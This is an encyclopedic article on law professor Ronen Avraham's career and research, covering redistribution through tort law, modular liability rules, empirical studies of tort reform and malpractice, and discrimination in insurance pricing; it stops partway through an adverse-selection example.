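# Ronen Avraham: career and research in torts, insurance and health law

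## Education, early research and academic posts

Ronen Avraham is a professor of law at Tel Aviv University who applies economics to torts, insurance and health law. He also teaches at the University of Texas School of Law in Austin. He built the Database of State Tort Law Reforms, which researchers use to study how American states have limited liability and damages in injury cases.

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the injured person can claim compensation. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg commits one. Law and economics is the study of legal rules by their effects on incentives and the resulting costs and benefits. In the cyclist's case, a scholar in this field would study how the prospect of paying damages changes the way people drive, and what they give up by taking more care. The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*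 treats liability rules as signals to potential injurers and victims about how they ought to behave. Avraham accepted this view early on, but he also kept asking who should end up with the money, a question most of his field leaves to the tax system.

### Training and posts

According to the curriculum vitae on Tel Aviv University's *Ronen Avraham* page, Avraham earned a bachelor's in law and a master's in finance from Bar-Ilan University in 1998. He was valedictorian of the law school and edited its law journal for two years. He clerked for Justice Theodore Or of Israel's Supreme Court. At the University of Michigan he earned a master's in law in 1999 and an SJD, a research doctorate in law, in 2003. In 2001, before finishing the doctorate, he taught two seminars at Michigan, one on distributive justice with Kyle Logue, who became his most frequent early co-author, and one on behavioral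 economics with James Krier.

Avraham joined Northwestern University in Chicago as a visitor in 2002 and became an assistant professor in 2003 and an associate professor in 2006. In 2008 he moved to the University of Texas School of Law as a full professor. He held a named chair there, which an older version of the school's *Ronen Avraham* page lists as the Thomas Shelton Maxey professorship. He also taught regularly in Israel. He visited Bar-Ilan in 2002, taught economic analysis of law at Tel Aviv between 2002 and 2009, spent 2013–14 at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, and returned to Tel Aviv as a visiting professor in 2014.

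In 2017 Tel Aviv University became his main post and the University of Texas School of Law his secondary one, reversing the earlier arrangement. Tel Aviv's *Full-Time Faculty* page still lists him in 2026, and the Texas law school's *Ronen Avraham* page gives his current title as Senior Lecturer.

He was president of the Israeli Law and Economics Association in 2017 and sat on the board of its American counterpart. Three Tel Aviv University centers list him among their people: the cyber research center, the AI and data science center, and the Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. All three reprint a general biography that does not mention computing. His work closest to the centers' subjects is a paper on how to divide liability between internet providers and their users, which was still in progress in 2020.

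### Should courts redistribute income?

While Avraham was still a doctoral student, he and Logue examined how a society that wants to move money from the rich to the poor should do so. They asked whether judges should help, for instance by making rich defendants pay more, or leave redistribution entirely to taxes and welfare payments. A working draft, Logue and Avraham (2002), lists Michigan addresses for both of them.

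Most legal economists already thought redistribution should be left to taxes, partly for practical reasons. A tort rule moves money only between people who happen to be involved in an accident together, so it redistributes haphazardly. Parties to a contract can also undo what a court does for one side. For example, if judges grant tenants more, landlords can raise the rent.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added a stronger argument in 1994, meant to hold even if courts were neither haphazard nor easy to get around. They defended it again in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (2000). In *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution* (2004), Avraham, Fortus and Logue laid out the argument step by step before attacking it.

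The argument is that an income tax discourages work because people keep less of what they earn, and that taking the same money through the courts would discourage work just as much. But the court would also change how people behave in the activity that the legal rule governs. As a simplified example, Avraham and colleagues use a "tort tax" equal to 1 percent of the gap between the injurer's income and $30,000. An injurer who earns $100,000 and loses in court pays $700 more than the harm, and one who earns nothing pays $300 less than the harm.

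Now suppose the harm is $10,000. The rich injurer stands to lose $10,700, so she would spend $10,500 to prevent an accident that costs its victim only $10,000. The poor injurer stands to lose $9,700, so he would not spend $9,900 to prevent the same accident, even though prevention is worth it. The tort tax therefore distorts both work and care, while an income tax distorts only work, which is why this is usually called the double-distortion argument. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that a government could always replace a redistributive tort rule with an efficient one and an adjusted income tax, leave everyone as well off as before, and have money left over. Taken literally, this means that courts should never redistribute income.

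In *Redistributing Optimally* (2003), Logue and Avraham accepted much of the practical conclusion. They judge an institution by how well it can observe the inequality in question and how well it can move resources once someone has observed it. The institution that observes best may not be the one that redistributes best, so a court might measure a loss and the treasury pay for it. For income, the tax system is probably best at both.

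They also examined a suggestion from behavioral economics that a tax people pay only if they cause an accident might discourage work less than an ordinary income tax does. Liability insurance would remove this advantage, because insurers would charge rich customers higher premiums to cover the tax. The uncertain tax would then become a regular income tax again, collected by insurers.

Their more original claim concerns inequalities that do not appear on a tax return. Here they took as their target "brute luck", which for them means misfortune from a risk that a person could not reasonably have avoided. Genes are one example. If the law forbids insurers to use certain genetic information when they set terms, people with healthy genes end up subsidizing people with unhealthy ones, and this may cost less to administer than a tax and a transfer. Healthy people could escape by not buying insurance,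 so Logue and Avraham considered pairing the ban with a duty to buy. At that point a premium looks much like a tax, and the private market starts to resemble Medicare. (Avraham came back to discrimination in insurance about a decade later.)

Logue and Avraham likewise treated damages for pain and suffering as a transfer from people who escape injury to people who do not. They thought the tort system was better placed than the tax system to make this transfer, presumably because courts already look closely at each injury. They also argued for a negligence standard that adjusts somewhat to the individual, since an old or disabled person may find it much harder than others to avoid an accident. They addressed only which institution should carry out redistribution once a society has decided how much it wants, and did not try to settle how much is right.

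The 2004 sequel challenged the double-distortion argument itself. Kaplow and Shavell's replacement scheme hurts nobody only if the government can work out which tax leaves each person as well off as before, and Avraham and his co-authors thought this was much harder than it sounds. A rich person can respond to a tort tax by taking more care or by working less, which lowers her income and therefore the surcharge. She will probably do some of both, in proportions that depend on how easily she earns money and avoids accidents. Kaplow and Shavell had predicted that the rich would take too much care, but Avraham and his co-authors used a graphical model to show that a rich injurer might also take too little.

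A single tax schedule for everyone on the same income would not make up for the switch. A clumsy driver and a skillful one with equal salaries fared differently under the tort tax, so one of them may lose when it is removed. A separate schedule for each person would work in theory, but the tax authority would have to know what each taxpayer earns, what she spends on precautions, how much harm she has caused and how accident-prone she is. Kaplow and Shavell had called their alternative simple, but Avraham and colleagues called it virtually impossible to implement.

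This is a good reply to the claim that all redistribution should go through taxes and that doing so leaves nobody worse off, but a weaker reply to the practical claim that taxes are better on average. Kaplow and Shavell had conceded in a footnote that in practice a few people might lose, and a government content with an average gain does not need to know what precautions each driver takes. Avraham and his co-authors agreed on practical grounds that most redistribution should go through taxes. The remaining disagreement, over whether courts should redistribute income seldom or never, is fairly narrow.

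In *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, Weisbach (2024) still calls the tax-only result widely accepted, but reports that critics now argue that politics may stop legislators from adjusting taxes when courts change a rule. In *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, Goldin and Liscow list other conditions under which the best legal rule may not be the efficient one, such as tax evasion and legal incentives that people barely notice.

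### Giving both neighbors a choice

Avraham's other early project was about courts that do not know how much the parties value what is in dispute. An early version won first prize in a student writing competition in 2000, and he published the finished article as *Modular liability rules* (Avraham, 2004).

His example is a factory that pollutes the air around a resident's house. In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules for such disputes. Under a property rule, the court might order the factory to stop, while under a liability rule, it might let the factory continue if the factory pays damages. The liability rule in effect gives the factory a call option, a right to buy the air at a price the court sets. Later scholars added put options, which let the owner of a right force the other side to buy it. Something like this happened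 in an 1895 Pennsylvania case, where a factory wall extended 1 3/8 inches onto a neighbor's land and the court let the neighbor choose between damages and removal.

Each of these liability rules uses one party's knowledge of how much it values the right. Avraham proposed combining two options to use both parties' knowledge. The resident may sell the right to the factory at the court's price, and the factory may immediately sell it back at the same price if it would rather shut down than pay. He called such combinations modular liability rules.

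To compare the rules, assume that the right is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to each side, that every value in that range is equally likely, and that the two cannot bargain. The court sets the price at 50. These are the average payoffs:

| Rule | Resident | Polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders the pollution to stop | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Polluter may buy at 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Resident may sell at 50 | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
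| Resident may sell, polluter may hand back | 56.25 | 6.25 | 62.5 |

In the last row, the right changes hands only when the resident values it below 50 and the polluter values it above 50, which happens a quarter of the time. Each side then gains 25 on average, or 6.25 averaged over all cases. A fully informed court would reach a total of 66.67.

The modular rule splits the gain evenly and ensures that neither party ends up worse off than under a plain order to stop, though it does not enlarge the total here. Under a simple call option, the resident has a one-in-four chance of having to give up, for 50, something she values more highly. A simple put option may force the polluter to pay for a right it does not want.

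The total changes when the court knows that one side probably values the right more. If the right is worth between 40 and 140 to the resident and between 0 and 100 to the polluter, the best price for a simple call option is the resident's average, 90, which gives a total of 90.5. Avraham's formula sets the modular rule's price at the average of one party's lowest likely valuation and the other's highest. Here those are 40 and 100, so the price is 70 and the total is 92.7. He showed that, for evenly spread valuations, modular rules produce a higher total when the gap between the parties' averages exceeds the gap between the widths of their ranges. When the averages are equal and the court is less sure about one party's valuation than the other's, an ordinary liability rule does better.

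It is hard to say how far Avraham's results apply in real courts. He described these rules as neglected by both judges and scholars, and his results assume that the court's estimates are unbiased and that the neighbors never make their own deal. He later studied private information in contract law with the economist Zhiyong Liu. Between 2006 and 2012, they published three papers on remedies for breach, including one on the injured party's option not to sue.

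### Luck in accident law

In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) returned to brute luck, this time with a more philosophical than economic approach. They argued against theorists of corrective justice, who hold that tort law rests on its own principle, that a wrongdoer must repair the loss the wrong caused. These theorists separate tort from distributive justice, which governs how a society shares benefits and burdens, and from retributive justice, which governs punishment.

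Avraham and Issa Kohler-Hausmann granted that one can draw these lines, but objected that luck decides which side of a line a person falls on. They described three people who go blind at twenty through no fault of their own. Amy is hit by a careless driver and, in most US states, can collect substantial damages from the driver or the driver's insurer. Bill has the same accident, but the driver who hits him has only the minimum insurance and no other assets, so Bill gets much less. Carol loses her sight to meningitis. She has nobody to sue and may have to rely on public medical coverage and a small disability benefit.

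The drivers' outcomes are just as uneven. David drives carefully every day except one, when he speeds to work, hits Amy and blinds her, and he owes her damages. Ed drives recklessly every day but never pays anything. He would have hit someone that same morning if a bird had not made the other driver swerve.

Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann argued that treating like cases alike would require two changes to accident law. People who create risks would have to bear some liability even when no harm follows, though not necessarily as much as those who cause harm. Victims with comparable bodily losses would have to receive compensation on equal terms, whatever the source of the loss. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann thought several schemes could meet these requirements, and their earlier working paper (2005) ended with a rough sketch of one.

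This is slightly at odds with the 2003 article, which had praised tort law as a way to compensate the unlucky for pain and suffering. Tort damages are available to Amy but not Carol. The argument also depends on the premise that justice should keep undeserved luck out of core areas of life, which Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann stated openly but did not defend. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had criticized egalitarians for caring too much about the line between luck and choice. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann found many of her points compelling, but answered that their argument would also hold on her terms, because people cannot function as equals without secure bodies, regardless of what injured them.

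## Measuring the effects of tort reform on malpractice payments and health care

How much Amy could collect would also depend on where she lived and when the driver hit her. Since the 1970s, and mostly since the 1980s, American states have changed their laws to limit liability or damages in injury cases. People call these changes tort reform, although some object that the name implies the old law was broken. Interest groups on both sides spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year fighting over them. Most of Avraham's statistical work measures the reforms' effects on malpractice payments, health care costs and how doctors treat patients.

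### What the reforms change

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham, 2007) examined the six most common kinds of reform. Caps on damages are among the most controversial. A cap on non-economic damages limits compensation for losses without a market price, chiefly pain and suffering. Many legislatures set this cap at $250,000. If a jury awards a patient $300,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 for pain, that cap reduces the total from $900,000 to $550,000. Other states cap punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant, or require stronger evidence to award them.

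Two more reforms change old court-made rules. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, so a hospital may pay for a mistake that was mostly the doctor's. Reform usually limits each defendant to its share. The collateral source rule stops defendants from subtracting what the patient's insurance has paid, and reform lets courts subtract it. The remaining reform allows or requires courts to spread payment of large awards for future losses over time, which can save the defendant money if the patient dies early.

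Non-economic damages attract so much attention partly because they are large, about half of the total award in some kinds of injury cases. Some scholars, drawing on insurance theory, also doubt that courts should award them at all. People buy insurance to have more money when they need it more. An injury that stops someone from working raises her need for money, but pain may not, since money often cannot relieve it. If doctors pass the cost of pain-and-suffering damages on to patients, patients are in effect paying for insurance they might not have chosen.

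Avraham added experimental evidence to this debate in *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law?* (2005). A year later, in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, he criticized the existing ways of setting the amount of these damages and proposed a change. He also warned that lawyers might get around a cap by presenting a client's pain as a reason for punitive damages. Pain-and-suffering damages might be justified as a deterrent as well as a form of insurance. If a surgeon's mistake leaves a retired patient in pain for years but costs her no wages, a court that ignores the pain gives the surgeon little reason to avoid the mistake.

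### Why earlier studies disagreed

By 2007, about a dozen studies had measured the effect of tort reform on malpractice payments or insurance premiums, and their results conflicted. Caps on damages appeared effective fairly often, while other reforms did only occasionally. The studies used different data and methods, and Avraham argued that many had also matched cases to the wrong law.

It is easy to misjudge which cases a reform covers. A legislature may pass a reform in July that takes effect in January. The reform usually applies only to injuries that happen after it takes effect, but some researchers used the date when the patient sued. And when a state supreme court strikes down a reform as unconstitutional, it treats the reform as never having been valid law, so the reform no longer applies even to cases that are already open.

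Illinois's cap on non-economic damages took effect in March 1995, and the state supreme court struck it down in December 1997. Avraham counted about 1,155 payments for injuries that happened between those dates. Insurers and other defendants made only about 80 of those payments before the ruling. A researcher who went by injury date alone would treat all of the payments as capped, when the cap applied to fewer than 7 percent of them.

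Avraham built the Database of State Tort Law Reforms (DSTLR) to give researchers one reliable record. The National Science Foundation helped fund it. The grant summary on Grantome describes a plan to cover more than 12 categories of reform since the 1960s, though the published database starts in 1980. Avraham checked existing lists against statutes and court decisions and found that they omitted some reforms and court rulings and gave some wrong dates. His own first draft, posted online in spring 2006, also had errors. Bentley MacLeod and Dan Carvell sent him a long list of corrections, and he accepted almost all of them.

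For each reform, the DSTLR gives the effective date, a short description and whether the jury may know about it. It also records whether courts upheld the reform or struck it down, and whether the legislature amended it. The latest edition, Avraham (2019), *Database of State Tort Law Reforms (7.1)*, covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1980 to 2020. He last revised it in October 2021, and the Texas law school's *Ronen Avraham* page still features it in 2026. Avraham calls the DSTLR the standard tool for research on tort reform, and its download page shows about 4,000 downloads. A 2008 study of childbirth by Janet Currie and MacLeod corroborated its dates, though MacLeod had already helped to correct them.

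In the notes to an earlier edition of his database, *Database of State Tort Law Reforms (3rd), 1980-2008*, Avraham (2011) warned that researchers can legitimately code the data in many ways. In his own files, he counted a reform that takes effect on or after July 1 as starting the following year. He marked most reforms only as present or absent, so a $250,000 cap and a $1 million cap are coded the same way. He also supplied a second version, labeled "clever", that does not count reforms that probably make no difference, such as caps too high to affect most awards.

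### Comparing states before and after

Reliable dates make it possible to compare a state that changes its law with one that does not. In an invented example, State A adopts a cap, and its average health insurance premium rises from $5,000 to $5,300. In State B, which has no cap, the average rises from $4,800 to $5,200. Premiums rose by $300 in State A and $400 in State B, so the estimated effect of State A's cap is a $100 reduction, even though premiums rose there.

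Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if premiums in State A would also have risen by $400 without the cap. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether premiums in the two states moved similarly before the cap. They must also consider whether the legislature adopted the cap because costs were rising unusually fast. Avraham's studies apply the method to many states and years and adjust for differences such as income or patients' age.

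### Smaller settlements, or just quicker ones?

The 2007 study used data from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. Avraham analyzed about 106,000 settlements for injuries between 1991 and 1998. Other studies had used samples of only a few hundred cases, and many had looked at court awards, even though more than 90 percent of malpractice cases settle.

He first compared malpractice settlements across whole states. Caps on non-economic damages reduced the number of settlements per 1,000 doctors by 10 to 13 percent, and limits on joint and several liability reduced it by 8 to 9 percent. Total payments per doctor fell by perhaps 15 to 20 percent after caps, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. The size of the average settlement did not clearly change.

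Then he turned to individual cases. As long as he ignored court invalidations, caps still had no visible effect on the size of settlements. Once he counted every case settled after an invalidation as uncapped, the effect became enormous. His estimates of −0.65 and −0.74 are on a logarithmic scale, which means that caps cut the typical settlement by about half. (In places the article describes this as a fall of 65 to 74 percent, which is too high.)

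A fall by half is hard to believe, and Avraham thought the real effect was probably much smaller. In the raw data, the average payment was $199,000 for capped cases and $262,000 for uncapped ones, a gap of 24 percent. Courts often strike down a cap within a few years, so the cases that settle while it is in force are the quick ones, which may also be the small ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also delay cases in the hope that a court will strike down the cap. Avraham's correction matched each case to the right law, but it also left him comparing quick settlements with slow ones. The fall in the number of settlements is probably more reliable, because it does not depend on this correction.

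Installment payments also seemed to reduce settlements a great deal, but only two states had changed that rule during the period, and Avraham distrusted the estimate. He did not think fewer cases were necessarily a good thing. Lawyers pursue only a small fraction of severe medical injuries, so doctors may already face too little legal risk for careless treatment.

Avraham also suspected that lawyers adapt to reform, for example by taking different kinds of cases. In *From PI to IP*, Avraham and Golden (2018) considered whether personal injury (PI) lawyers respond by moving into intellectual property (IP). In an earlier conference version, they combined the DSTLR with data on court filings and found that patent and copyright suits in federal courts had increased significantly in states with tort reform.

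They considered two explanations. The "retooling" hypothesis is that injury lawyers who lose business turn to patent and copyright law, where independent inventors and startups may need someone to bring a lucrative case. The "vacuum" hypothesis is that judges with fewer injury cases can handle other suits faster, or have time to adopt rules that attract patent owners. Faster courts should also attract trademark suits, so an increase only in patent and copyright suits would suggest retooling. But new court rules could also favor particular kinds of suit, and the lawyers and their previous work can't be identified from the total number of filings.

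### Does tort reform make health insurance cheaper?

Malpractice awards, malpractice insurance and legal costs make up at most 2 percent of American health spending, so cutting them cannot save much. Supporters of tort reform hope to save more by reducing defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 2002 the US Department of Health and Human Services asserted that limiting unreasonable non-economic damages could cut health costs by 5 to 9 percent, and that the savings would let at least 2.4 million more Americans get insurance. But reform could also raise costs if doctors who worry less about lawsuits make more mistakes or perform more procedures that are profitable but unnecessary.

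*The Impact of Tort Reform on Private Health Insurance Coverage* (2010) tests indirectly whether tort reform makes health care cheaper. Avraham wrote it with Max Schanzenbach, a law professor at Northwestern, where Avraham had taught. They reasoned that if reform makes care cheaper, more people should have private insurance, especially people who are sensitive to its price. Using survey data on about 2.1 million working adults from 1981 to 2007, they compared two price-sensitive groups, the self-employed and unmarried people up to 35, with older married employees, whose coverage barely responds to price.

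When Avraham and Schanzenbach left out weak reforms, they found that each additional major reform raised health insurance coverage by 0.85 percentage points among the self-employed and 1.05 points among the young and single. With stricter controls, the effect on the young and single shrank by about half but remained statistically significant, while the effect on the self-employed was no longer significant. They concluded that tort reform lowers health care costs, at least for these groups. They expected a very small effect on national coverage because most people are less sensitive to price.

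Avraham, Schanzenbach and the economist Leemore Dafny ran a more direct test in *The Impact of Tort Reform on Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance Premiums* (2010). They used data on plans that large employers offered between 1998 and 2006, covering about 10 million Americans a year. They followed the same plan over time so that a company's switch to a more expensive plan would not distort the comparison. Before the reforms, premiums in self-insured plans, where the employer pays the workers' medical bills, had not followed a noticeably different path in the states that adopted the reforms than in other states.

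They estimated that adopting all seven common reforms would lower premiums in self-insured plans by 2.1 percent. When they examined the four main reforms together, caps on non-economic damages and collateral source reform each lowered premiums by about 1 percent, and the other two had no clear effect of their own. These reductions are well below the 5 to 9 percent that the government had suggested, but they are probably too large to come from malpractice costs alone. A cap that eliminated a quarter of those costs would save at most half a percent of health spending, so most of the reduction would have to come from changes in treatment.

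Premiums did not fall in plans where an insurance company bears the cost. More than 90 percent of these plans were health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which limit care by having patients go through a primary-care doctor. Even among self-insured plans, most of the reduction came from preferred provider organizations (PPOs), which restrict patients less. Caps on non-economic damages lowered PPO premiums by about 3.3 percent. Avraham and colleagues suggested that HMOs had already cut much of the defensive medicine that tort reform would otherwise reduce. They could not rule out other explanations, such as HMOs attracting patients who are less likely to sue.

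In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office considered this research and other recent studies when it estimated that a package of federal reforms would save about 0.5 percent of national health spending. One reason the estimate was not higher was that many states already had some of the reforms. Premiums and coverage do not measure whether patients were better off. If doctors stopped ordering a useful test, premiums might fall while patients suffered pain and lost wages, which premiums do not reflect.

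### What happened to heart attack patients

In *The impact of tort reform on intensity of treatment* (2014, in print 2015), Avraham and Schanzenbach studied how doctors changed their treatment, using hospital records of almost 1.5 million heart attack patients aged 45 to 90 between 1998 and 2009. Heart attacks suit this kind of study because almost everyone who has one and reaches a hospital is admitted, whatever the malpractice law. Heart surgeons also have good reason to care about that law, since patients sue about 19 percent of them each year.

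Besides drugs and monitoring, doctors had two main treatments. In an angioplasty, they open a blocked artery from the inside with a thin tube and a balloon. In bypass surgery, which is more invasive and pays better, they route blood around the blockage. Patients with three or four blocked arteries normally need a bypass, but for those with one or two, the doctor can often choose either treatment.

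After states capped non-economic damages, the share of patients who received either angioplasty or bypass surgery fell by 1.25 to 2 percentage points, from an overall rate of 41 percent. Angioplasties fell by about 2 points, but bypasses rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points. Bypasses increased mainly when doctors had a choice and the patient had insurance.

This increase has two possible explanations. Doctors may have already thought a bypass was better for some patients but avoided it because complications could lead to a lawsuit. Or the cap may have made it safer for them to choose the more profitable operation, a practice Avraham and Schanzenbach call offensive medicine. They favored the second explanation because fear of lawsuits should also affect the treatment of uninsured patients, while a hospital has little to gain from operating on someone who cannot pay. Total costs fell by up to 4 percent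 in some versions of the analysis, and deaths from coronary heart disease did not rise. The data on deaths are reassuring, but they cannot show whether surviving patients had more complications or needed another operation later.

Other researchers have also found mixed effects. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that reforms such as caps cut medical spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent. Their later estimate, which took HMOs into account, was about 4 percent. Frank Sloan and John Shadle found no significant effect in 2009, though with much smaller samples. Currie and MacLeod found that caps led to more unnecessary cesarean sections and more complications, while limits on joint and several liability had the opposite effect. They thought this was because those limits put more of the liability on the doctor making the decision. Ity Shurtz found that a cap in Texas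 led to more intensive treatment of mothers when the treatment was profitable and less intensive treatment when it was not.

Shurtz's result fits the heart study well, and may help to explain why studies of total spending find so little effect. Moghtaderi, Farmer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Medical Liability Reform on Coronary Artery Disease Management*, describe earlier evidence of effects on doctors or total spending as weak, and suggest that totals may hide changes in particular decisions. *Medical Malpractice Reform and Defensive Medicine*, a study of caps that states adopted between 2002 and 2005, criticizes earlier work for relying on small samples, narrow groups of patients or old reforms, and for not checking whether trends already differed between states. Avraham's health studies checked for earlier trends and used large samples. But the heart study covers only one kind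 of patient, and only eight states adopted or dropped a cap during its period.

### Private firms as medical regulators

Avraham did not take his results as a reason to campaign for caps. In 2009 he, Charles Silver and David Hyman published a newspaper opinion piece against Texas-style caps, and he titled a 2010 book chapter *Tort Reform May Reduce Healthcare Costs, but It's No Silver Bullet*. He proposed instead to let private firms write medical guidelines and to make those firms liable for them. He made this proposal in the Huffington Post in July 2009 and in *The Economists' Voice* that August. A month later, he replied in *The Economists' Voice* to a critical comment by Jonathan Carmel. A longer version, *Private Regulation*, followed in 2011.

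A cap on damages reduces what a doctor has to pay, whether the doctor did too little or operated needlessly. Liability for guidelines would instead fall on whoever decides what good care is. Suppose a firm issues a guideline advising emergency doctors not to scan patients with a certain kind of headache, and some of those patients have bleeding in the brain. Because the firm might have to pay damages, it would have good reason to study the evidence before issuing the guideline. If it recommended scans for everyone to be safe, a competitor could offer hospitals a guideline that wastes less money.

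Jena and a co-author (2015) provide some indirect support for concentrating on standards. They estimate that current liability rules improve the quality of care only modestly, and suggest this may be because courts judge doctors by what is customary in the profession. Under that test, a doctor who follows a bad custom faces little risk of liability, whether or not damages are capped.

But private guidelines would create new problems. Courts would have to decide whether a guideline was reasonable given what the firm that wrote it knew at the time, and hospitals might prefer guidelines that recommend profitable operations. The firm would also need a great deal of money or insurance, because a mistaken guideline, unlike most mistakes by a single doctor, could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

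## Discrimination in insurance pricing and in tort damages

In 2003, Avraham and Logue suggested that forbidding insurers to use some genetic information could spread the cost of bad luck. About ten years later, they examined more generally which differences between customers an insurer may use. Avraham also studied a similar practice in American courts, which often use an injured child's race and sex to estimate what the child would have earned.

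Discrimination in insurance pricing and in tort damages is statistical, which means treating a person according to the average risk or earnings of a group, without hostile intent. For example, a car insurer may charge a careful nineteen-year-old man extra because young men as a group have more accidents.

In *Discrimination and insurance*, Avraham (2018) distinguished direct from indirect statistical discrimination. Discrimination is direct if the insurer uses the sensitive trait itself, such as sex, and indirect if it uses something that correlates with the trait. In 2011 the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex. But European car insurers may still charge more for bigger engines, and since men tend to drive more powerful cars, some of the old price difference can return.

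### What American states allow

In the United States, the states make most insurance law. Many insurance scholars assumed that every state forbade insurers to use race. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), Avraham, Logue and Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, checked this assumption. With a team of assistants, they collected the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as of 2012.

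They looked at nine traits: race, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, age, genetic test results, credit score and zip code. They did this for life, health, disability and car insurance, and for property and casualty insurance, which includes home insurance. That makes 2,295 combinations of trait, type of insurance and jurisdiction, and each got a score:

| Score | What the law does |
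|---|---|
| −1 | Permits insurers to use the trait |
| 0 | Does not address it |
| 1 | Bans "unfair discrimination" without naming the trait |
| 2 | Limits use of the trait in issuing, renewing or canceling policies |
| 3 | Bans its use in those decisions, or limits its use in setting prices |
| 4 | Bans its use in setting prices |

Avraham and his co-authors had predicted that every state would ban the use of race, national origin and religion in all five types of insurance. Only 12 jurisdictions banned the use of race in all five, though they put the number at nine in a footnote to their follow-up article. More than half had no ban on using race in life, health or disability insurance, and 23 had none in car insurance.

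Race, national origin and religion were still the most heavily regulated traits on average, followed by sex and then sexual orientation. Age was the least regulated. The rules for some traits varied widely by type of insurance. Forty-eight jurisdictions banned the use of genetic tests in health insurance, but only two did so in life insurance. Every jurisdiction except Montana expressly allowed life insurers to consider sex. States had passed these rules after the Supreme Court ruled against sex-based workplace pensions in 1983, because they worried the Court might extend the ruling to life insurance.

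Avraham and colleagues suspected that virtually no insurers openly priced by race, even where it was not banned. They thought legislators might have considered a ban unnecessary or believed that federal law already contained one. Federal law mostly does not, and Wriggins (2022) notes that it does not directly ban race discrimination in car insurance. She adds that property and car insurers have moved from explicit racial exclusions to neutral-looking tools such as credit scores and algorithms, and that state law has not kept pace.

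Many of the laws in the middle of the scale only require an insurer to show that a trait correlates with risk, which may be easy. So in practice, the difference between scores of 1 and 3 may matter much less than the difference between a ban and anything weaker.

In a sequel the same year, *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz tried to explain the pattern with three factors. Legislatures are more likely to address a trait if it predicts claims. They tend to permit its use if a ban would cause adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the remaining pool becomes more expensive to insure. They tend to restrict its use if people regard that use as illicit, for instance because it adds to the disadvantages of a group that has long suffered discrimination.

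This fits the broad picture fairly well. The strictest rules are in car and home insurance, where the law or a mortgage lender usually requires coverage, so low-risk customers cannot easily leave. Life insurance is voluntary, and someone who learns she has a dangerous gene could buy several policies, or sell one to an investor.

Avraham and his co-authors also wanted regulators to use the three factors. Most states forbid "unfair discrimination" in insurance without defining it. Colorado's insurance regulator decided that the phrase covered discrimination by sexual orientation in health insurance, and Avraham and his co-authors approved. They reasoned that health costs probably differ little by sexual orientation, so a ban would cause few people to leave the insurance pool, and that social norms had turned against such discrimination.

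The model is less convincing in its details. Avraham and colleagues built it on the data that had just contradicted their prediction about race, and they applied it flexibly. They used adverse selection to explain why car insurance generally has stricter rules than life insurance, but switched to predictive value to explain the rules on race. They admitted that they could not easily explain why states hardly regulate the use of age in disability insurance. A pattern in existing statutes also does not make those statutes right. They answered that the norms behind the pattern have force of their own, but that claim needs a separate argument.

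### Fair and just

Avraham worked on that argument in the 2018 chapter, starting with the law's inconsistent treatment of women's longer lives. The US Supreme Court had ruled that employers' pension plans could not charge women more, or pay them less each month, because they live longer. Yet American life insurers may usually charge women less for that reason. European law forbids the discount on life insurance but allows some pension plans to pay men and women different benefits. Avraham found no principle that explained these differences and complained that philosophers wrote about discrimination too abstractly to help.

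He proposed a two-stage test with his own definitions of "fair" and "just". A practice is fair if it is acceptable without regard to costs, and just if it is acceptable once policymakers have counted all the costs.

Whether a practice is fair depends on the trait, the type of insurance and what the insurer does to the customer. Avraham asked whether people can control the trait, whether it changes during their lives, whether it causes the risk or merely correlates with it, and how well it predicts the risk. He also asked whether using the trait reinforces a stereotype and whether people have used it to discriminate in the past. No single one of these questions determines whether using a trait is fair. The law protects religion even though people can change it, while a car insurer may turn away blind people even though they did not choose to be blind. Using age may be more tolerable than using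 race because most people are both young and old at some point in their lives.

Health insurance matters more to a person's place in society than travel insurance does, so discrimination in health insurance needs a better justification. Refusing to insure someone is usually worse than charging them more. It might therefore be fair to make insurers accept people with serious illnesses but allow higher premiums for them.

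The second stage concerns the harm that banning or allowing discrimination can do. A ban may hurt the people it was meant to protect. After the European ruling, researchers found that life insurance premiums rose for women and car insurance premiums rose for young women. A ban may also cause adverse selection or change how people behave outside the insurance market. Allowing discrimination can change behavior too. If insurers may use genetic test results, some people will avoid tests that could have led to early treatment.

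Credit scores in car insurance illustrate the whole test. The scores predict claims, although nobody is sure why. People have some control over them, and an insurer that uses them usually raises the price rather than refusing coverage. But critics say they stand in for race and income, and many people need a car to get to work. A policymaker could reasonably decide either way. Avraham assumed, for the sake of argument, that the practice was unfair.

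Now suppose the state bans it. Drivers with low scores should pay less, so the ban seems to help the people it was meant for. To see how adverse selection could spoil this, take an invented market for optional coverage of a driver's own car. There are 100 drivers with high scores, who cost the insurer an average of $600 a year, and 100 with low scores, who cost $1,000. Before the ban, each group pays its own average. After the ban, everyone pays the same premium, which starts at $800. Some drivers with high scores decide that this is too much and leave, and the premium has to rise:

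| | High-score drivers insured | Low-score drivers insured | Premium that covers claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | $800 |
| After 40 leave | 60 | 100 | $850 |
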